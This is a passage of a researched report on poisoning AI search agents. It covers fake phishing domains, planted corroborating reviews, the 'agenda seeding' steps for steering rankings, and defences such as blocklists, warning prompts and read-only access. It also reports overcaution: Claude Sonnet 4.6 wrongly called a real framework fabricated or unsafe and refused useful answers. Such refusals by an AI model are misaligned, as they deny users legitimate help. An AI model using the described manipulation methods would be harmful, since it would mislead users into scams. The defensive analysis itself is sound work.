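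A detector that relies on a model's knowledge instead of a list can miss most malicious links. Luo, Peng and colleagues tested one called PhishLLM on links from risky AI search answers, and it caught 2 of 83 malicious links. About half of the 83 led to other kinds of malicious site, which an identity check isn't designed to catch, but the other 40 or so were phishing links. A detector that used GPT-4.1 to examine each page's address and code caught 67 of the 83, with 13 false alarms.

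### How late blocklists are

A blocklist is a list of known bad addresses. Browsers and crypto wallets use blocklists to warn people before a page loads. An agent could use the same lists to remove bad links from its answers.

The main weakness of blocklists is delay. Lim and colleagues found that the median domain registered for phishing was 16.3 days old when it first appeared on a blocklist. A domain can sit unused for a while after registration, so people may have been at risk for less time than that. The delay also varied by brand, and fake United States Postal Service sites were blocklisted after only 1.4 days. AI assistants were repeating Germain's hot-dog article within 24 hours of its publication, so an agent could recommend a fake site weeks before any list includes it. Phishing domains stayed online for an average of 11.5 days after being listed, which is when a blocklist is most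 useful.

Lists also disagree. PhishDestroy's report on debank[.]info, which carried the title of DeBank's tracker, shows that no security vendor flagged the site, although it was on five public blocklists. For debank[.]biz, 3 of 94 scanners raised an alert, while MetaMask and the Security Alliance (SEAL), a non-profit that fights crypto theft, both listed it. An agent that checked only one source could easily have missed either site. An agent that required an exact match with debank.com would have rejected both from the day they were registered.

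*PhishLang* (2024) found that Google Safe Browsing and Microsoft SmartScreen, the warning systems in major browsers, had low initial coverage of the phishing sites it discovered. Coverage improved a lot after the researchers reported the missed sites. This suggests that the main obstacle is often getting reports to the companies that run these systems.

Crypto companies have tried to speed this up. SEAL (2025) joined with MetaMask, Phantom and two other wallet companies to share reports in real time. Its tool records exactly what a site showed a visitor and attaches cryptographic proof, so software can confirm the report without an analyst. This also helps against cloaking, because the tool records the page that the scammer hides from scanners. SEAL reports more than 200,000 blocked domains, but that count doesn't show how many the system missed. SEAL also describes how thieves adapted to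 each earlier improvement, for example by moving to new pages faster when lists updated faster.

Wallet software also varies in how well it warns about payment addresses, which are separate from websites. *WalletProbe* (2025) found that 29 wallet extensions gave no warning when a user sent funds to a known phishing address. Seven others recognised an average of 8.56% of such addresses, and none that had been flagged in the previous two months. Users therefore can't rely on a wallet to stop a payment that began with an agent's bad link.

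### What AI companies offer

Developers who build on AI search can restrict which sites it uses. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a filter that takes up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes a similar filter for Claude that accepts an allowed list or a blocked list, but not both in one request.

A list of allowed sites works well for a narrow task. A company could build an assistant that searches only the official sites of the ten financial services its staff use, so a new fake domain would never appear in the results. Such a list can't work for a general assistant, because people ask about far more than 100 services. According to OpenAI's documentation for a related setting, no filter applies unless the developer sets one.

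Both companies' filters automatically include subdomains, which can let in pages published by strangers. A developer who allows google.com also allows sites.google.com, where the fake Wells Fargo page was. The filters control which pages the search returns, but not which addresses the model writes. If a developer allows reddit.com, the agent can read a fake DeBank address in a comment and repeat it.

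Web searches may also return sources from blocked domains. One developer reported this in 13 of 213 tests, or about 6%, in a post on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*. Someone else couldn't reproduce the problem, and the developer later said it hadn't recurred in two or three more runs. The evidence is weak, but it gives developers a reason to check the final answer as well.

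OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that ChatGPT applies before it opens a page automatically. An attacker might trick the agent into opening an address that contains the user's private data, which would put the data in the attacker's logs. To prevent this, OpenAI checks whether its independent web index already lists that exact address as public. If it doesn't, the agent looks for another source or asks the user before opening the page.

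OpenAI's check doesn't verify who owns a site, and OpenAI doesn't claim it does. A fake tracker would often pass, because a scammer who wants search engines to find a page has to make it public. OpenAI gives two reasons for not simply using a list of trusted sites. Frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings. Many legitimate sites also forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. An agent that compares domains should therefore follow any redirects and check the final address.

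### Where the reference comes from

If an agent can't rely on the web for DeBank's address, a reference directory that collected the address from the web may be no more reliable.

The procedure still requires trust, but in sources that are harder to corrupt. Anyone can publish a page about DeBank in an afternoon, but changing its address in two directories that review their entries takes more work and is more likely to attract attention. How much this helps depends on how each directory handles edits. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes KnowPhish, which builds its list of brands partly from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. This gives KnowPhish broad coverage, but an attacker may be able to edit Wikidata too.

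If agents rely on a few registries, those registries also become attractive targets, because one false entry could mislead every agent that uses it. A registry could reduce this risk by delaying changes to a company's listed web address and notifying the company through the contact details already on file. The delay would inconvenience companies that had legitimately changed their web address.

References also go out of date. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) criticises detectors of this kind because they depend on a current list and miss brands' new addresses. If a company has moved to a new domain and its entry is old, the agent will reject the real site, which is inconvenient but safe. If the company has also let its old domain expire and a scammer has bought it, the agent will recommend the scammer's site. The domain's registration date can reveal this, because it will be later than the date of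 the entry.

For people who already use a service, the best reference may be an address they saved themselves. Netcraft suggests that companies advise customers to save the correct login link. Someone who saved DeBank's address years ago doesn't need an agent to find it again, and an agent with access to the bookmark could check other addresses against it. This doesn't help first-time users, and it fails if the saved address was wrong.

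### The cost to new and small services

A strict check withholds some correct links. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 links, 17 of which are malicious, in line with the share of bad answers Netcraft found. With the error rates from the registration test, it would stop practically all of the 17, but it would also reject

$$983 \times \frac{295}{1{,}498} \approx 194$$

genuine links. That is more than 11 correct links lost for each fake stopped.

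For an established service, wrongly rejecting genuine domains should do much less harm in practice than the test results suggest. The test covered up to 50 domains per brand, many of them obscure, while people who ask where to log in usually want the main one. If the agent rejects a genuine second domain, it can still offer the main site, so the user loses very little.

A new service has no such fallback. MetaMask's *How to manage security alerts to protect your wallet* describes a "Verified" badge for websites whose domain matches a recognised official identity. It warns that a missing badge doesn't mean a site is unsafe, but users may still take it as a sign of danger. MetaMask also says reviews of wrong classifications can take several business days, so a small company's site could stay misclassified for most of its launch week.

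Koide and colleagues also tested their defence on 250 legitimate but little-known websites. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 3 of them, slightly fewer than with a simple prompt. Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model, wrongly flagged about 63, up from about 16 with the simple prompt. A company that uses a cheap model to check links could therefore harm small sites without noticing.

An agent can limit this harm by treating contradicted web addresses differently from unconfirmed ones. A site that uses DeBank's name on another domain, with no link from debank.com, contradicts the reference, and the agent should reject it. If no registry lists a tracker, the agent could name it, explain that it couldn't confirm the web address, and leave out the clickable link. Some users will then search for the name and may click a fake site. That risk might be acceptable for a tracker that needs only a public wallet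 address, but it probably isn't for a wallet download, where the agent would do better to recommend an alternative whose web address it can confirm.

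## Weighing evidence, screening text and limiting what the agent may do

An agent asked which portfolio tracker is best has to judge what other pages say about each one, because checking who owns a web address doesn't show which tracker is best. Researchers have tested several ways to make that judgment safer, and developers can also limit the damage when the agent judges wrongly.

### When three sources count as one

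Cross-checking, or comparing several sources before relying on any of them, only helps if the sources are independent. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which two claims are independent only if they trace back to no common source. Ten pages that repeat one press release are therefore not independent.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that Tallybrook, the invented tracker from earlier, is honest. Suppose also that a reviewer who has really tested a tracker is four times as likely to praise an honest one as a dishonest one. Three independent favourable reviews raise the chance to

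$$\frac{4^3}{4^3 + 1} \approx 0.98$$

If two of the reviews just reword the third, all three rest on one test, and the chance that Tallybrook is honest is 80%. If a scammer wrote all three, they would have appeared whether or not Tallybrook was honest, so they give the agent no reason to go above 50%. An agent that only counts reviews will be 98% sure in every case.

Sharing an origin doesn't always make a second report worthless, since two reviewers can notice different things in the same security audit. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, uses a more precise condition. A new report $Z$ adds nothing if

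$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

where $\Theta$ is the truth the agent wants to know, $R$ is the set of reports it already has, and $I$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about $\Theta$ beyond what $R$ reveals.

Bara proves that an agent can't generally check this condition from the reports' text, because copies and independent reports can look identical. In one experiment, a language model wrote up to 32 reports on the same evidence, and a program combined them as if they were independent. The program's stated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32. Grouping similar reports didn't fix the problem, because the number of groups depended heavily on wording and hardly at all on the number of separate pieces of evidence.

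Some tests of agents make counting sources look more reliable than it is. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), several articles support each true claim, while a planted false claim typically appears in only one. An attacker who can publish the same false claim on three pages can remove that difference.

### Models that mistake echoes for confirmation

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether 12 models notice when several pages rely on the same source. In each of 100 scenarios, the models received five pages about a fictional subject that all ultimately relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the source's claim as established fact in 29% to 96% of scenarios. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in at most 5%, and they still accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims that had independent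 evidence.

The weak source's own wording made this fairly easy. When the researchers wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only the citations between them, GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 were the only models that still treated claims from one shared origin very differently from claims with two separate origins. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 presented most of the shared-origin claims as fact. A scammer wouldn't admit to guessing, so the neutral version is a better guide to how models would handle planted reviews.

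Even the neutral version is easier than a real attack, because its pages cite the source they share. Planted reviews don't have to cite one another, which leaves an agent nothing on the page to trace. It would need outside evidence, and Luo and colleagues suggest page histories, the dates when a claim first appeared and links between publishers.

A model can also notice the problem but lose that information when it passes its work on. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the sources, it judged 97 of the 100 weak cases correctly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict as a separate label cut this to 3. A research agent that splits a question among several models could use the same method, but it would also pass on wrong verdicts.

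### Ten agents against planted evidence

A televised investigation in March 2026 showed that fake sources that agree with one another can mislead chatbots in public use. According to Bi and colleagues, the programme's makers invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. This case resembles a fake portfolio tracker more closely than the hot-dog article does.

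Bi and colleagues built HAE-GEO, a controlled test of the same problem. In their November 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues report the test's main finding as a "corroboration trap", in which agents get worse at recognising suspicious evidence when poisoned pages support one another.

The researchers gave ten agents 120 product questions and a collection of 72,039 genuine pages, to which they added 770 poisoned ones. The invented brands, the false claims and the number of poisoned pages stayed the same at all three levels of the attack, and only the presentation changed. These are the average shares of runs in which an agent that had seen a fake brand went on to endorse it:

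| How the pages presented the claim | Standard prompt | Prompt with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion, typically in a personal or forum post | 43% | 29% |
| Worked into a guide, ranking or review | 48% | 36% |
| Backed by ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback | 51% | 39% |

A judge model also scored, from 0 to 2, how well each agent recognised that the evidence was unverifiable or only seemed independent. With the standard prompt, the average score fell from 1.02 for bare assertions to 0.33 for the best-supported version. Endorsement rose by only 8 percentage points over the same range, so agents must often have passed over a fake brand without working out what was wrong with it.

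Apparent agreement may not be the only cause of the drop in recognition, because the best-supported pages also looked more official than forum posts. The test doesn't separate the two effects.

Bi and colleagues found that Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B both endorsed fewer fake brands when they could search repeatedly than when they could search only once. With the standard prompt, turning on reasoning also cut endorsement by 10 points for Kimi-K3 and 16 for Qwen3.8-27B. Luo and Chen found that reasoning had the opposite effect on two small models, but those models had a fixed set of results and couldn't look for more evidence.

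### Warning the model

The easiest defence is to tell the model to be suspicious. In HAE-GEO, agents found independent evidence about the fake brand in about 2% of runs without a warning and 17% with one. The benefit varied a lot between models. For the best-supported claims, the warning cut Kimi-K3's endorsement rate from 36% to 19%, but GPT-5.6-sol's only from 47% to 43%.

Bi and colleagues' data suggest that agents rarely went back to check a fake brand they had already accepted, but often corrected themselves when they did. With the warning, there were 23 runs in which an agent visibly accepted a fake brand and then found independent evidence about it, and in 17 of them it dropped the brand. This differs from the paper's own conclusion that checking rarely leads agents to correct themselves.

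The warning also led agents to make 1.8 more searches or page visits per question and use about a quarter more tokens, the units of text that developers pay for. Answers to the attacked questions became slightly less useful for all ten models.

Chen, Ren and colleagues tried a warning in SearchGEO. Their prompt ranked types of source by reliability, asked for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and told the model to treat web content as potentially hostile. They also ran the models in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with close to its default settings and without the warning. These are the attack success rates:

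| Model | No defence | Warning prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning cut the attack success rate by 6.8 to 11.4 percentage points. On Gemini 3 Flash, it reduced the success rate of false evidence in hidden text from 18.2% to zero, but it didn't help against citation chains, whose success rate went from 65.9% to 68.2%. A chain of three planted pages seems to satisfy a rule that calls for two or three sources.

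OpenClaw made Gemini 3 Flash more vulnerable to forged authority, an attack in which an invented institute recommends the product. The attack succeeded in 27.3% of cases without OpenClaw and 59.1% with it, but became less successful against the other two models. Chen, Ren and colleagues didn't identify which part of OpenClaw was responsible. Developers therefore can't assume that a model tested on its own will perform the same way in a finished product.

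### Changing what "best" means

An attacker can influence a comparison without claiming that the product is the best. Luo and colleagues call their version of this "agenda seeding". For a portfolio tracker, it might work as follows:

1. The attacker publishes a sensible buying guide that recommends well-known trackers but adds that reviewers overlook an important measure, the "sync integrity score".
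2. The agent reads the guide and searches for the score.
3. It finds the attacker's other pages, which report that Tallybrook has the highest score by far.
4. It ranks Tallybrook first.

The researchers tested this on 20 types of consumer product, using invented brands and a small simulated web. The attacker controlled three pages and promoted the third-best product. When those pages simply called it the best, the agent made it its top pick in 0% of runs with plenty of genuine coverage and 6% with little. With agenda seeding, the figures were 16% and 28%.

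They then tried four defences with two of their three models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Defence | Attacker's product chosen, under attack | Best product chosen, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Discard pages that contain orders to an AI | 20.0% | 100% |
| Drop searches that stray from the user's question | 20.0% | 100% |
| Tell the agent to cross-check its sources | 8.8% | 86.2% |
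| Mark pages found through a term that only one site had used | 15.0% | 100% |

Discarding pages that contained instructions to the agent had no effect because the attacker's pages contained none. Telling the agent to cross-check worked best, but partly because the agent then made fewer recommendations. With this defence, it declined to choose a product in 12.5% of runs even when there was no attack, and under attack it picked the best product slightly less often than it did with no defence.

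Marking single-source terms had no such drawback, but an attacker could get around it by using one more website. When two sites mentioned the invented measure, marking reduced the attack success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%.

### Screening what the agent reads

A developer can also remove suspicious text before the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this against WARP, their attack, which adds a sentence or two to pages the public can write on.

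The simplest defense was to block eight sites with user-generated content, including Reddit. This completely stops the attack on those sites. Across 176 questions, Co-STORM's reports scored 4.26 out of 5 for quality with the block and 4.30 without it. The loss is small, but the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and could miss the value of first-hand experience. Someone comparing trackers might well want to read other users' complaints. Blocking these sites also does nothing about a scammer's own website, such as the fake DeBank page.

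Zhang and colleagues also tried filtering out unnatural text by measuring perplexity, which is how hard a passage is for a language model to predict. Such filters catch some older attacks that rely on garbled strings of words. But the planted promotions were more fluent than ordinary comments, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would delete real people's posts and keep the attacker's. Removing low-perplexity text instead wouldn't help much, because the best of the three measures would tell a planted snippet from a genuine one in only about two-thirds of pairs.

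Checking finished reports didn't work either. An attacked report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to one another. This comparison is a little unfair, because those clean reports answered different questions and would naturally differ more. Still, an attack that adds one recommendation to a long report changes little, and a real user has no clean copy to compare it with.

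Another option is to have a language model inspect each snippet for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimated what this would cost but not how well it would work:

| Agent | Extra model calls per question, user-generated pages only | Extra model calls per question, every page |
|---|---|---|
| STORM | 5.3 | 28.4 |
| Co-STORM | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| OmniThink | 1.4 | 5.9 |

Inspecting only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of calls, while inspecting everything would add 33% to 61%.

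### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious links are rare. In Netcraft's 2026 test, 0.28% of the links that assistants gave were malicious. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious links and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Both rates are illustrative. The chance that a flagged link is really malicious is

$$\frac{0.0028 \times 0.95}{0.0028 \times 0.95 + 0.9972 \times 0.05} \approx 0.05$$

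or about one in twenty. Out of 100,000 links, the detector would catch 266 of the 280 malicious ones and wrongly flag 4,986 safe ones.

Users would see these mistakes often. Answers in Netcraft's test had about seven links each, so if the errors are independent, about 30% of answers with only safe links would have at least one flagged by mistake.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few malicious links. If the detector caught every malicious link but flagged 5% of safe ones, only about one flag in twenty would be correct. If it caught 95% of malicious links but flagged only 0.1% of safe ones, about 73% of flags would be correct.

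The harm from a false alarm depends on how the agent responds to it. If the agent leaves out one of seven links without saying so, the user usually loses little, but if it leaves out the only login link, the answer is useless.

### Refusing real products

A cautious model can fail by rejecting real products. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend OpenClaw add-on skills for ten high-stakes tasks. With no planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe in 8 of the 10 cases, even though OpenClaw is real, and didn't give a useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer every time.

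The positions reversed under attack, when GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of the 18 invented skills and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none. GPT-5.5, a larger model, accepted 16. So Claude's perfect score partly reflects a tendency not to recommend anything of this kind.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't show this reluctance in 11 clean cases about another agent framework and ordinary developer tools, where it wrongly rejected nothing. When the researchers lowered the stakes of four tasks by having the skill only read information, such as reporting flight prices instead of booking flights, the model stopped denying that OpenClaw was legitimate. It still gave no useful answer in three of the four.

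A new portfolio tracker could face the same problem, especially if it asks users to connect a wallet, because an honest tracker missing from the model's training data may look much like an invented one.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Developers can also restrict what the agent can do, on the assumption that it will sometimes be wrong. The usual restrictions are read-only access, spending caps and human approval.

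**Read-only access** is the most reliable of these for protecting funds. An agent that summarises a portfolio needs only public wallet addresses and exchange keys that can't trade or withdraw. Even if a poisoned page leads it to try to move money, it can't. The agent could still reveal the user's holdings to someone else, so the developer also has to limit where it can send data.

**Spending caps** limit the size of a loss but do little to stop small payments. The fake Python library that Zscaler found had a $3 fee. Suppose a company lets each agent spend $20 a day. An agent that kept encountering the scam could pay six times, losing $18, without reaching its cap. If 1,000 agents did this, the company would lose $18,000 a day. A company-wide cap would catch this sooner. Requiring approval for the first payment to any new recipient could stop it at the start, whatever the amount.

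**Human approval** is only as reliable as the information the person sees. A misled agent will send a request such as "licence key needed to fix the error, $3". The amount and the reason both look fine, but the licence doesn't exist. A person who reads only this summary sees the attacker's claim repeated by the agent, with no independent evidence to check it against.

Asking for approval only when the agent is unsure would probably make things worse. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested two open-weight models by putting a false document in their search results. The models gave the planted answer to about 80% of questions. They also searched less and reported higher confidence than without the document, so a confidence threshold would let many of the wrong answers through. The questions were very hard, and the larger model got only about 22% right without an attack, so the models may have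 been unusually likely to accept a ready-made answer. But the result fits SearchGEO, where models rated their own compromised answers much more highly than an outside judge did.

An approval request would be more useful if ordinary software filled in the important facts, such as the recipient's address, whether the company has paid it before, and when someone registered the website that requested the money. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) similarly proposes that groups of cooperating agents have their tasks and permissions recorded separately from anything the agents claim. An agent that has accepted false information then can't give itself or another agent permission to act on it.

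None of these restrictions makes a recommendation more accurate. Luo and colleagues note that some security designs fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted pages. This can protect actions such as sending messages, but a research agent has to change its plan based on what it reads. An agent with no access to money can still tell someone that Tallybrook is the best tracker, and that person can then connect a wallet and sign whatever the site presents.
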